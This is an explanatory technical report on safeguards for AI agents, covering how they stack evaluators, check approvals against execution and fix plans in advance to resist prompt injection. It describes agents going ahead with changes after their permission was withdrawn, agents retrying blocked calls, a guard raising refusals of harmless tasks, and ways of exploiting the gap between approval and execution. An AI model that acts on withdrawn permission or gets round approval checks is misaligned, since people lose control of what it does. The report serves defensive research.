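A developer can require two evaluators to approve each action. The rates for the pair are:

- miss rate = m₁ × P(the second misses, given that the first missed)
- false-block rate = f₁ + (1 − f₁) × P(the second blocks, given that the first allowed)

A second evaluator used this way can only lower the miss rate and raise the false-block rate, which is the opposite of what Claude Code's reasoning step does.

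Jing and colleagues measured this trade-off on 1,215 requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two systems that decide access by formal rules. They used the systems' decisions as the correct answers. They ran three evaluators separately, then combined the saved verdicts. In the table, "Safeguard" refers to GPT-OSS Safeguard, an OpenAI model for applying written policies.

| Evaluators that must approve | Forbidden requests approved (of 448) | Lawful requests approved (of 767) |
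|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| Safeguard | 12 | 588 |
| Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 648 |
| Qwen3.5-9B and Safeguard | 11 | 503 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard | 0 | 586 |
| All three | 0 | 502 |

Adding Safeguard to Qwen3.5-27B removed the model's one wrong approval but blocked another 171 permitted requests. Qwen3.5-27B had let a user called Bob view a folder because he owned a document inside it, although the rules gave him no right to the folder itself. Safeguard blocked that request, but it also stopped Diana from viewing an expense claim she had submitted, because it missed a chain of rules that let submitters view their claims.

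Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on the share of requests that are forbidden, which was about 37% in the test. At that rate, Safeguard is worth adding only if a wrong approval does more than 171 times as much harm as a wrong block. If only 10 requests in 10,000 were forbidden, as in the earlier example, the threshold would be about 100,000 times. This estimate is very rough because it depends on a single wrong approval, but it shows how much harm a second evaluator can do by wrongly blocking many requests.

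Adding a weaker evaluator to a stronger one can block more lawful requests without preventing any more wrong approvals. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B together made the same single wrong approval as the larger model alone, but blocked 109 more lawful requests. A developer who started with the smaller model would see a large improvement from adding the larger one, but would get better results by using the larger model alone.

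The benefit of a second evaluator also depends on how much its misses overlap with the first's. Two evaluators with 17% miss rates would both miss 2.9% of dangerous actions if their errors were independent, and 17% if they missed exactly the same ones. In the test by Jing and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B approved 11 of the 12 forbidden requests that Safeguard also approved. The expected number would be seven if their misses were independent. Twelve is a small sample, but the result suggests that the same requests were hard for both.

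Larger studies of language-model judges have found the same tendency. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) found that judges of agent actions share errors even when they come from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studied panels that assess text by majority vote and found almost no benefit from adding judges beyond the fifth. A panel of any size was equivalent to only about two or three independent judges. The testers in Anthropic's experiment also caught few of the commands that auto mode had missed. A check that relies on different evidence, such as a lookup in the supplier register, seems more likely to help than another model reading the same text.

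Two evaluators cause less disruption if they wrongly block the same actions rather than different ones. But *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that this advantage of overlap can disappear when safeguards run together. It tested seven defences meant to stop chatbots from giving harmful answers. When the defences ran separately, 60% of the harmless prompts drew a refusal from at least one of them, compared with 81% if their refusals had been independent. The assembled system refused 83%, because the defences affected one another. Developers therefore need to test the complete system, since the error rates of separate evaluators don't reliably predict its error rate.

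### What agents do after a block

The harm from a wrong verdict also depends on what the agent does next. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) followed agents after a guard called AttriGuard blocked their actions. In one test condition, the guard blocked 13 unauthorised actions, and in 12 of those cases the agent went on to reach the authorised result. It also blocked nine authorised actions, after which the agent never reached the right result. The numbers are small, but they are reason to be cautious about Anthropic's view that a false block usually leads to just one retry. A guard that misunderstands a legitimate action may block every reasonable version of it.

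Telling an agent why the guard blocked its action can reduce the number of blocked calls. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which tests guardrails verified with the proof checker Lean, found that agents given no explanation often repeated the same call. Without explanations, one small model, Qwen3.5-2B, made 271 blocked calls in attempts at 141 different actions. With them, it made 144 blocked calls in attempts at 104. Across five models, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. Agents also became more likely to meet the missing requirement, for example by getting the user's confirmation, and then complete the action. They did so for 9.1% of denied actions, up from 5.5%. Overall task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance.

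Feedback is most useful when the guard can distinguish a harmful request from a bad step in a legitimate task. Tri-Guard, the guard model by Sun and colleagues that can request a revision, learned this distinction from its training labels. The correct answer was to refuse if the user had asked for something harmful, and to revise if an injected instruction had misled the agent during a legitimate task. GPT-5.4 wrote an explanation for each example, and the researchers discarded those whose verdict disagreed with the label. For an invoice with a fraudulent account number, a useful explanation would be that the number came from a note on the invoice and that the agent should pay Harlow's registered account instead.

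Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to produce Tri-Guard, then compared the two models in the same revision loop. The results below are averages over four agents that received malicious instructions in tool results.

| Guard | Attack success rate | Legitimate tasks completed | Agent refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 41.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B without the training | 5.4% | 26.5% | 53.2% |
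| Tri-Guard | 7.8% | 72.7% | 16.1% |

The untrained model stopped slightly more attacks, but often by making the agent abandon the task. With Tri-Guard, the agent completed nearly three times as many tasks, but attack success was 2.4 percentage points higher. The increase was larger when the malicious instruction appeared in the user's own request, where attack success rose from 5.6% to 13.0%. Tri-Guard also made agents more likely to refuse harmless tasks. On AgentHarm's harmless tasks, Qwen3-32B refused 1.1% of the time without a guard and 17.1% with Tri-Guard.

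Each revision gives the guard another chance to miss a dangerous action, so the miss rate for single verdicts doesn't measure the chance of a miss over the whole loop. The attack success rates in the table account for this, because a harmful action at any step counts as a success. After Tri-Guard asked for a revision, the next check approved or refused the new version in 93.4% of cases, and only 2.5% reached the limit of three attempts. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, the average time per step rose from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds, and the longest steps took more than 27 seconds.

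*OSGuard* allows two revisions of each blocked action. When the agent runs out of attempts, Tri-Guard's loop ends the task without running the action, while the guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) block the call permanently and alert a person, who receives the full history and all the feedback so far. For the Harlow payment, that history would show each account number the agent had tried and why the guard had rejected it, which is much more useful than a prompt showing only the latest number.

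## Changes between approval and execution

An evaluator can correctly judge an action to be safe, but the action can still cause harm if something changes before it runs. Two security research projects had described this problem by 1978. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) analysed it for Unix programs.

### A file that changes between two steps

Their standard example is a program that runs with full system privileges and saves data to a file for an ordinary user. It should write only to files the user has permission to change, so it checks the user's permission for a given file name, then opens the file by that name. Between the two steps, the user can remove the file and make its name point to the system's password file. The check was correct when the program made it, but the program then writes to a file the user has no right to change.

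Bishop and Dilger show that such a flaw exists only if there is an interval between a check and an action that relies on it, and someone untrusted can change the relevant facts during that interval. If only trusted users can alter the directory that holds the file, the interval is harmless.

A file's path lists every directory leading to it, so replacing any of those directories can change which file the path refers to. A file descriptor avoids this weakness because it refers directly to an open file and no other program can redirect it.

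These flaws are hard to find by reading code. Bishop and Dilger used a simple tool to scan the source code of sendmail, a mail program, and it reported 24 suspicious intervals. Only five were real, and one of those let a user read other people's confidential files or mail. They also showed that no general procedure can decide whether a program has an exploitable flaw of this kind.

### Why agents have longer gaps

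In the Unix example, the check and the action are consecutive steps in one program, usually a tiny fraction of a second apart. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent typically takes 5 to 15 seconds for one step of reasoning. An evaluator adds more delay. Caper's median approval, for example, takes 3.2 seconds. If the harness refers the action to a person, the gap lasts until that person answers, which could be the next morning. One approval may also cover many steps, as when a user accepts a whole plan or writes a standing rule, and the last step may run long after the first.

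*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measures the gap from when the system collected the information the evaluator used, which is before the verdict. If the harness looks up Harlow's account and the evaluator then takes three seconds to reach a verdict, the information is already three seconds old when the approval arrives.

Suppose relevant changes happen at random, at an average rate λ. The chance of at least one during a gap of length t is

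P(change) = 1 − e^(−λt)

If colleagues change a shared record once an hour on average, the chance that it changes between approval and execution is about 0.3% for a ten-second gap and 63% for an hour-long gap. These figures cover only accidental changes. The risk from an attacker may be much higher, because an attacker can choose when to act.

*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), which studies agents that operate a computer through its screen, calls an action stale if it was valid when the agent generated it but a change on the screen has since made it invalid. The paper also points out that an agent can look too early and reason about a page that is still loading, so acting as fast as possible doesn't always help.

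### Four things that can change

Suppose an evaluator correctly approves a payment of £1,840 to Harlow Printing. Any of the following could make the approval wrong before the payment runs:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The action's arguments | The harness saves the call while it waits for approval, and the version it reloads has a different account number |
| The object a name refers to | The call pays "Harlow's registered account", and somebody edits that entry in the supplier register |
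| The surrounding state | A colleague pays the same invoice by hand |
| The permission | The manager withdraws approval of the invoice because the goods never arrived |

All four can happen without an attacker. A colleague may be working on the same records, or the agent may make a new plan while it waits.

### Changed arguments and changed objects

The call that runs may differ from the one the user or evaluator reviewed. The harness may save the approved action, reload it later and rebuild the call from the saved parts. *From Approval to Execution* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the user approves a write to one file and the rebuilt call writes to another, while the approval record still looks valid.

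Lobster, a program that runs workflows, has both a safe and an unsafe version of the process for checking a saved workflow before running it. The unsafe version reads the workflow again after checking it, so it will run a replacement made in between. The safe version runs the copy it checked. Both versions check the same fields, so a list of those fields would not show the difference. An attacker must be able to edit the saved workflow during the pause before it runs, which limits the number of systems at risk.

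An agent can also change the arguments by mistake if it has to write the call out again. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which models had to include in each proposal the version number of the record they had just read. Phi-4-mini wrote a different number in 43.7% of its proposals, and Llama-3.2-3B in 36.5%. These are very small models, and the Qwen and Gemma models in the same tests copied the number faithfully. Still, a harness that keeps the approved call avoids the problem.

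Sometimes the call stays exactly the same but a name in it comes to mean something else. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories about approvals in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all of which the vendors have fixed. In five of them, something changed after the approval:

- a script had new contents
- a command's name led to a different program
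- a working directory's name led to a different place
- an approved entry for a tool server contained a new command
- a queued action still ran after the operator had tightened the policy

The first four resemble the Unix flaw because a familiar name refers to something nobody had approved. The last is a change in permission.

In the other 12 advisories, the approval had never covered what ran, and nothing changed afterward, so a more recent check would not have helped. For example, one product showed the user a command but left out some of its arguments. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro does not treat the collection as an estimate of how often approvals fail.

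### Changes in the surrounding state

Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, tested how surrounding files can alter the effect of an approved command. The agent, Claude Code, had approval to run "git commit", which records changes in a project's history. The test project had a hook, a script that runs automatically before each commit, and this hook added every changed file to the commit. The agent ran exactly the approved command, but in 9 of 20 runs (45%) the commit included an edit to a notes file that the approval did not cover. The hook was there from the start, but the files it added depended on what had changed by the time the command ran. Wang set up the hook for the test, so the 45% is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary projects.

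Many changes are harmless. In an example from Zheng, Long and colleagues, an agent plans to promote a snapshot (a saved copy of some data) that has passed validation. A new audit entry doesn't affect whether the promotion is safe, but a failed validation does. A system that stopped for either change would block a lot of legitimate work.

Zheng, Long and colleagues also tested how well a last-minute check works when the check and the write are separate steps. They used a PostgreSQL database and 16 operations, such as restarting a job or granting a role, and forced each change to occur between the check and the write. The agent's write was unsafe in 45.5% of trials, with or without the check. This matches the share of test conditions that made the action unsafe (5 of 11), so the check seems to have caught none of the harmful changes. The test was designed to produce the worst case. In practice,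 many changes would come before the check, which could then catch them, but running the check later would still leave a gap before the write.

The agent itself can cause the change. If a payment service completes a transfer but its reply gets lost, an agent that tries again may pay twice. Santos-Grueiro found that all five tested models sent two approved changes to the same support ticket in one message. The first change gave the ticket a new version number, and under the study's rules the approval for the second was valid only for the old version. The software made the second change anyway in all five cases. A user might also approve two payments because the bank balance covers either one, but the first could leave too little for the second.

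### Withdrawn permission

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice that they have lost permission. The instructions for 18 tasks allowed the agent to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through each task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many runs ended with the agent completing the task without permission.

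| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The three strongest models nearly always stopped when they received a notice, so they seem to have understood the rule. But only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool. In 34 of 36 runs, it checked the tool after the change. Fable 5 has fewer runs because Anthropic's safeguards blocked some of the requests.

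An agent can't respond to a change that comes after its last check. LangChain, a framework for building agents, can pause a call until a person approves it, but then runs the call without checking whether the facts have changed. In 23 test runs, the owner changed something relevant during the pause, and all 28 pending writes went ahead without valid permission. The model didn't run between the change and the write, so a more capable model would have done no better.

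Standard benchmarks can miss these errors. Santos-Grueiro ran five models on three customer-service tasks from τ-bench and withdrew the agent's permission just before its first change to the database. Four models still made the change in every run, and the official scoring gave them full marks because it checks only the final contents of the database.

### Mind the Gap

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to study the check-to-use gap in AI agents. Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, has 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. They reviewed the tasks by hand and judged 56 vulnerable, because an early call reads something and a later call depends on it not having changed. For example, an agent might look for a free hour in a calendar and then book it. A change could cause an error in any of these 56 tasks, but the study doesn't measure how often one would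 do harm.

Three defences were tested, with GPT-4o as the main model. One rewrote the user's request to discourage vulnerable plans, but the number of such plans fell only from 55 to 53.

Another method tried to detect vulnerable sequences. GPT-4o read the descriptions of every pair of tools and flagged the pairs that could form a risky check and use. A monitor then looked for those pairs in the agent's calls. It detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference sequences and 14% in the agent's own. The 25% figure is recall, although the paper's summary calls it "detection accuracy". Lilienthal and Hong attribute the missed cases to the monitor's reliance on tool descriptions, since they had also considered the request and the plan when they labelled the tasks by hand.

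The third defence fused two tools into one, so that the second operation followed the first without another model call. In the Slack tasks, the only ones where fusing was tested by itself, this cut the average interval between the operations from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. For changes that occur at random times, the risk would fall by a factor of about 24. But a change can still occur within 0.07 seconds, and an attacker who can try repeatedly may eventually succeed in making one. Fusing also prevents the agent from reacting to the first result before the second operation runs, and an evaluator that checks individual calls could no longer intervene between the two.

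With all three defences together, the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs to five. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, which are 83% of the total. It may include only the cases that the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 is about eight. If so, both figures omit most of the vulnerable runs.

*Mind the Gap* studies checks that the agent makes itself, not approvals from a separate evaluator. Both can be out of date by the time the agent acts, but fusing the agent's tools into one call doesn't shorten the time between an evaluator's approval and the start of that call. If a person takes an hour to approve the call, the information behind the approval may be an hour old when the call starts.

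### Pages that change before the click

Jiang and colleagues studied the gap in ten open-source web-browsing agents. Web pages often change while an agent is deciding what to do. On the Forbes homepage, for example, an advertisement can appear over the spot the agent has chosen to click, so the click opens the advertisement.

The tests used nine constructed pages and five real websites, and covered three kinds of change. The layout can change, as on the Forbes page. A value can change, such as a ticket price that rises from $500 to $700 after the user has set a limit of $600. Something can also expire, such as a one-time password.

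All ten agents failed every test in which a value changed or an item expired. Seven also failed every layout test. The other three select a page element by its identity instead of clicking at a screen position, so layout shifts didn't redirect their clicks. Selecting by identity doesn't help when the correct button stays in place but the price beside it changes.

The finding that all ten agents are vulnerable covers failures that differ in seriousness. A purchase above the user's limit costs money, while an expired password usually just means the agent has to start again.

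Jiang and colleagues then added a check to one of the agents, a sample application from OpenAI. The check records changes to the page while the agent plans, and cancels the action if there have been any by the time the agent is ready to click. The agent had failed at least once in each of the 14 cases without the check, but never failed in ten runs of each case with it. Instructing the agent to watch for page updates made no measurable difference, probably because it still chose its action from an old view of the page.

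About 0.13 seconds remain between the last check and the click. An attacker would struggle to time a change to fall within this interval, because the page has no way to detect when the agent will finish planning. The check may also stop harmless actions, since many pages refresh their advertisements constantly. The results don't show how often this would happen, because all 14 cases involved a change that mattered.

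### How long an evaluator's approval stays correct

Shraga and colleagues come closest to measuring how quickly an evaluator's approval goes out of date. They simulated five systems that adjust themselves as conditions change, including a sensor network and an online marketplace. They used a fixed rule to judge each proposed action twice, first on the system's state at the time of the check and then on its state eight simulation steps later. If the system acts every quarter of a second, eight steps is a two-second delay.

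The verdict changed in 5.3% to 48.4% of cases, depending on the system. Some of these changes were from block to approval, so a correct block can also become outdated. Measured separately, 3.4% to 24.7% of correct approvals were no longer correct after eight steps.

A faster evaluator would have helped in only some systems. In the marketplace, 16.5% of verdicts had changed after one step and 32.7% after eight. In two other systems, nearly 48% had already changed after one step, so reducing the delay from eight steps to one would have made almost no difference.

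Shraga and colleagues also tested four language models as judges, and each approved some actions that were invalid by the time of execution. That count includes actions that were already invalid when checked, so it combines the judges' mistakes with approvals that were correct when given but later became outdated. The simulated systems also change constantly, whereas a supplier's bank details may stay the same for years. The rates therefore can't be applied to payments or coding.

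### The July 2026 survey

Researchers paid little attention to this problem until recently. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 on the security of agents' actions. Only two of them, *Mind the Gap* and the browser study, were mainly about the check-to-use gap. Six were about access control, and another six tested whether agents could break out of their restrictions or carry out risky actions.

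Rashidi argues that the same flaw appears under other names, because many systems check something once and trust it from then on. For example, a harness may accept a tool's description when the user first connects the tool and never check whether the supplier has changed it. Checking again just before each use might help with both problems, but the papers on tool descriptions and those on the check-to-use gap don't cite each other.

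The survey also describes a related flaw in Claude Code, which Anthropic has since fixed. When a user opened an untrusted project, older versions could run the project's code before the user had said whether to trust it.

The count of two papers probably understates the amount of research, because the search wasn't exhaustive and Rashidi placed each paper in only one category. The count is also out of date, since several studies of expired approvals, rebuilt calls and changing screens appeared between August and November 2026. Most of these studies introduce the change deliberately, so they show what happens when something changes between approval and execution but provide little evidence of how often that occurs in everyday use. A company could estimate this for its own agents by logging the relevant facts at approval and again at execution, then counting how often a difference would have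 changed the verdict.

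## Tying execution to the approved plan

A binding lets an action run only if the action and its objects are the same ones the evaluator approved. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a version of this idea in European rules for remote payments, which require the code a payer enters to be linked to the amount and the payee, so that changing either makes the code invalid. The same principle works for agents, but covering all four kinds of change takes several mechanisms.

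### Binding one payment

Suppose an evaluator approves the payment of £1,840 to Harlow Printing. The system first writes the action in a canonical form, which means that the same action always produces exactly the same text. Otherwise, two programs could write the same payment with its fields in a different order and seem to disagree. Kodathala and colleagues use RFC 8785, a standard that fixes the order of fields and the format of numbers in JSON. In simplified form, the payment becomes:

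`{"account":"...4471","amount":"1840.00","currency":"GBP","payee":"Harlow Printing","tool":"pay"}`

The system then computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the text. Any change to the text produces a different digest, and with a good hash function, nobody can find a second text with the same one. The digest covers the action and three other items:

d = H(action, policy version, expiry time, single-use number)

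Here H is the hash function, applied to the canonical form of all four items. The policy version identifies the rules the evaluator applied, and the single-use number distinguishes this approval from every other. The evaluator signs the digest with a key that the agent can't access, because an attacker who changed the payment could otherwise compute a matching digest. *ZeroGate* (2026) describes a working system of this kind that uses a SHA-256 hash and a digital signature.

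The executor, the component that carries out the action, then takes these steps:

1. It recomputes the digest from the call it is about to run and checks it against the signed one.
2. It checks that the approval hasn't expired and that the policy version is still current.
3. It marks the single-use number as used.
4. It runs the call.

If the last two steps run in the wrong order, a lost reply from the bank could lead to a second payment. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) therefore reserves the number first and rejects a second request even if the first one failed. *Agenra* (2026) also uses up an approval when the tool fails. The drawback is that a payment that actually failed needs a new approval. *PACE* (2026) points out that a single-use approval limits how often the executor sends a call, but not how often the outside service acts on it. Its executor retries only when it can prove that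 the first call never went out.

The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built also stores the approved call and runs the stored copy. If the agent resubmits the call with different arguments, the gateway returns an error and runs nothing.

For the Harlow payment, this binding stops a changed account number, a changed amount, a second use of the same approval, and a payment under rules that the company has since replaced. It doesn't help if the call pays "Harlow's registered account" and somebody edits the register after approval, because the text of the call stays the same. The system should therefore look up the account number before approval and bind the approval to that number. Even then, the digest can't show that a colleague has already paid the invoice or that the manager has withdrawn approval.

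Many agent frameworks lack this basic protection. Kodathala and colleagues tested eight approval mechanisms for it. Three passed, one passed in part and four failed. For example, OpenAI's Agents SDK rejects a resumed call if its arguments have changed, while LangGraph and Agno run whatever arguments are in the saved state. In five frameworks, an approved call could also run twice if someone restored an earlier state.

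In scripted tests, attacks that replaced an action's arguments or reused an approval always succeeded when the approval wasn't tied to the action, and never succeeded against the gateway. Tying approvals to actions rules out these attacks by design, so the result confirms that the gateway works, but the tests didn't measure how common such attacks are. The gateway's own processing took a few milliseconds, so computing time is no reason to leave it out.

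### What the evaluator reads before it approves

A digest protects the exact call, but the evaluator may have based its verdict on something else, such as the agent's description of the call. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 language models 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they read the agent's description, and 98% when they read a summary the gateway generated from the call itself. In one case, the agent emailed a report to the user's boss and copied in an outsider. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's description, which left out the outsider, and refused it when they read the gateway's summary.

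With the gateway's summary, the models also refused 16% of the harmless requests, up from none. Most of these refusals came from placeholder text in the test messages, which the models treated as a mistake. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. The evaluators in Claude Code and Codex already receive the exact action, so this finding matters most for systems where the agent writes its own approval request.

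### Binding the files behind a command

A command often runs instructions from other files, and a digest of the command doesn't cover them. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) demonstrates the problem. In one public project, the approved file starts a deployment, but other files define the permissions that the deployment grants. Hossen edited one of those files to give a role write access to a storage area. The approved file was unchanged, so the digest check passed. In another project, a one-line edit to a settings file lowered the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero.

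Ordinary development often produces changes of this kind. Hossen examined the history of 20 public projects and found 542 saved changes to files that the approved run would read. In 296 of them (54.6%), the approved file itself stayed the same. Three projects account for 203 of the 296, so the share varies widely across projects. The count covers long stretches of each project's history, not the time between an approval and a run, so it is most relevant to standing approvals, which can last for weeks.

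The remedy is a digest over every file that the run reads. With this digest, a standing approval would have needed renewal after about one change in ten. Working out which files to include is harder. Hossen asked Claude Code and Codex to do this for four tasks, and they covered all the necessary files in 59 of 62 runs. But for one deployment, 16 runs produced five different sets of files, and two of them left out every file that defined the cloud resources. A digest does not show that a file has been left out. Hossen therefore recommends that the checker get the list of files from the deployment tool's record of its inputs, or use one that the project maintains and reviews.

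For a single run, a developer can avoid the problem by approving one saved version of the whole project and running exactly that version. In either case, the executor has to run the copy it checked.

### Conditions on the current state

A version condition cancels an action if the facts behind the approval have changed. The approval records the version number of each relevant record, and the executor compares these numbers with the current ones:

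pay only if version(invoice) = 12 and version(register entry) = 5

If a colleague pays the invoice, its record moves to version 13 and the executor cancels the planned payment. The executor also cancels it if someone edits Harlow's register entry, or even if someone corrects a spelling mistake in the invoice's description, which has no bearing on the payment. If the executor instead checks the relevant facts directly, such as whether the invoice is unpaid, it cancels fewer legitimate payments, but a developer has to identify all those facts in advance.

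*PACE* ties each approval to the versions of the resources involved and of the run's overall state. It describes a case in which a fixed policy isn't enough. Two actions are each acceptable when the system checks them, but the second writes a protected value into a file before the first uses it. *PACE* prevents this by blocking other actions it controls from changing the state while the first one runs. This presumably slows down agents that work in parallel.

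A withdrawn permission needs a separate check. Just before the payment, the executor can look up whether the manager's approval of the invoice still stands. *Sovereign Execution Broker* checks for revocation at this point. The lookup shouldn't depend on the agent, since most of the models in Santos-Grueiro's tests often failed to use a status tool. Rashidi found that packages of agent skills also lack a later check: the harness checks their signature only at installation.

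Each of these checks leaves a short gap before the action, unless the check and the action are one operation. Many databases can test a condition and make a change in a single step that no other change can interrupt. A payment service could offer a similar operation, such as "pay this invoice if it is still unpaid and approved". The fused tools that Lilienthal and Hong tested shorten the gap but do not eliminate it.

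Jiang and colleagues point out that web pages don't offer a combined operation, because a browser treats the agent's click like any other input. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a partial substitute that compares the recipient and amount in the outgoing request with the approved values and cancels the request if they differ. This check catches a page that replaces the recipient after approval, but it doesn't detect that somebody else has just paid the invoice.

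The table shows how each mechanism deals with the four kinds of change.

| What changes | Action digest | Content digest | Version condition | Fresh permission check | Check and action in one operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action's arguments | Blocks the changed call | No effect | No effect | No effect | Not needed if the executor runs the call it checked |
| The object a name refers to | Helps only if the call contains the object itself, such as an account number | Blocks changed scripts and files, if the list is complete | Cancels the action if it covers the changed entry | No effect | Prevents a change after the last check |
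| The surrounding state | Stops only a second use of the same approval | Covers only listed files | Cancels the action if it covers the changed fact | No effect | Prevents a change after the last check |
| The permission | Catches a new policy version or an expired approval | No effect | Helps only if the permission is part of a listed record | Blocks the action if someone has withdrawn permission | Prevents a withdrawal after the last check |

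### CaMeL and plans fixed in advance

Other designs fix the whole plan before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. The best-known, CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), divides the work between two models. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes one as a planner that never sees the tools' outputs, and the other as a quarantined model that reads those outputs but makes no decisions.

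The planner writes its plan as a program. For the Harlow payment, the program could have four steps:

1. Find the approved invoice from Harlow Printing.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the amount.
3. Look up Harlow's account in the supplier register.
4. Pay that amount to that account.

A note on the invoice might mislead the quarantined model, but that model has no tools and can't add a step to the plan. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from, so a rule can forbid payments to an account number taken from an invoice.

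The plan can therefore be fixed before all of its values are known. It leaves a blank for each missing value and specifies where that value must come from. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes two ways an injection can succeed against such a plan. It can cause a call the plan doesn't contain, or it can corrupt a value the plan uses. A monitor that enforces the plan stops the first. The second doesn't require a malicious instruction. *SPA* (2026) gives the example of a transfer that follows the intended steps but goes to a bank account chosen by the attacker.

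This would happen to the Harlow payment if step 3 took the account number from the invoice. The amount in step 2 does come from the invoice, so the company might also compare it with the purchase order. Once the system has filled in the blanks and checked them, it can bind the complete call with a digest. The plan also needs its own binding. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) describes a digest over a whole plan, but its prototype doesn't check the individual calls when they run.

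Fixed plans work best when the task is predictable. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches (points where the program chooses between paths), compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo. About 24 of the 40 branches depended on a language model's judgement. Hostile text can't add a step to such a plan, but it might still influence which branch the program takes, and more branches give an attacker more opportunities to do this.

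*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) tested a similar separation, in which untrusted content reaches the acting agent only in restricted forms, such as a choice from a fixed list. An unprotected calendar agent leaked private information in 63% of email threads. The separation stopped every leak, and the agent scheduled meetings as well as before. For an agent that fixes software bugs, attack success fell from 98.9% to zero, but the share of bugs it fixed also fell, from 68.3% to 45.0%. This agent probably got worse at its task because bug reports often don't fit into a fixed format as easily as meeting times do.

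### Progent and AgentSpec

Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), fixes the agent's permissions and leaves the order of its steps open. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy that lists the permitted tool calls and the permitted values of their arguments. The model can propose changes to the policy as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the new policy P′ with the old policy P. The change takes effect automatically only if

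A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

where A(P) is the set of calls that P permits. A change that permits anything new needs approval.

Suppose the first policy for the Harlow task allows the agent only to read the invoice and the register. Adding a payment would expand the policy and need approval, but limiting an approved payment to the account ending in 4471 would narrow it and take effect automatically. If the policy permitted payments to any account, a model misled by the invoice could therefore narrow it to the attacker's account without approval. Progent guarantees that permissions don't grow without approval, but the permissions that remain after narrowing can still be wrong.

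On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time against an unprotected GPT-4o agent and 1.0% of the time with Progent. On ASB, the rates were 70.3% and 3.9%. Progent had little effect on ordinary tasks. In these tests, the system approved every expansion automatically, so the solver's check didn't stop any. The low rates therefore mainly reflect how well the model that wrote the policies resisted the attacks. Attack success was slightly lower when the system refused every expansion, and it fell to zero when a person reviewed them. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so there were few to review. Letting the model update the first policy led to better security and task completion than freezing it.

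In AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), people write the rules in advance. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. A company could write a similar rule to stop payments to accounts that aren't in its supplier register.

AgentSpec's rules prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions and all hazardous actions by agents in simulated household tasks. The checks took milliseconds. But the rules have to cover the right cases. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the household rules, they caught only 71% of the hazards. In tests with self-driving cars, hand-written rules prevented traffic law violations in all eight scenarios, while o1's rules did so in five.

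### Intent Contracts

*Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) removes the planning model's access to tools. For each step, the planner writes a short contract with a goal, an exact quotation from the user and limits on the scope. Software checks that the user wrote the quoted words. A smaller, trusted model then compares the contract with the user's request and writes the tool call. This reverses CaMeL's arrangement, because the planner, not the model that writes the tool call, reads the untrusted content.

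The researchers tested this on 96 requests from AmPermBench, many of them vague. They compared it with two reviewers that could only approve or refuse the planner's own commands. One reviewer received the command and the user's request, and the other also received the planner's goal and quotation.

| Arrangement | Completed safely (of 96) | Unauthorised change (of 96) | Median time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
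| Planner with tools, no review | 9 | 15 | 25 seconds |
| Review of the command | 10 | 10 | 82 seconds |
| Review of the command and stated intent | 7 | 2 | 96 seconds |
| Intent contracts | 12 | 10 | 179 seconds |

The contracts did not reduce unauthorised changes compared with ordinary review, and they took more than twice as long. There were fewer unauthorised changes when the reviewer saw the planner's intent, but this was partly because the agent made any changes at all in only nine of those runs.

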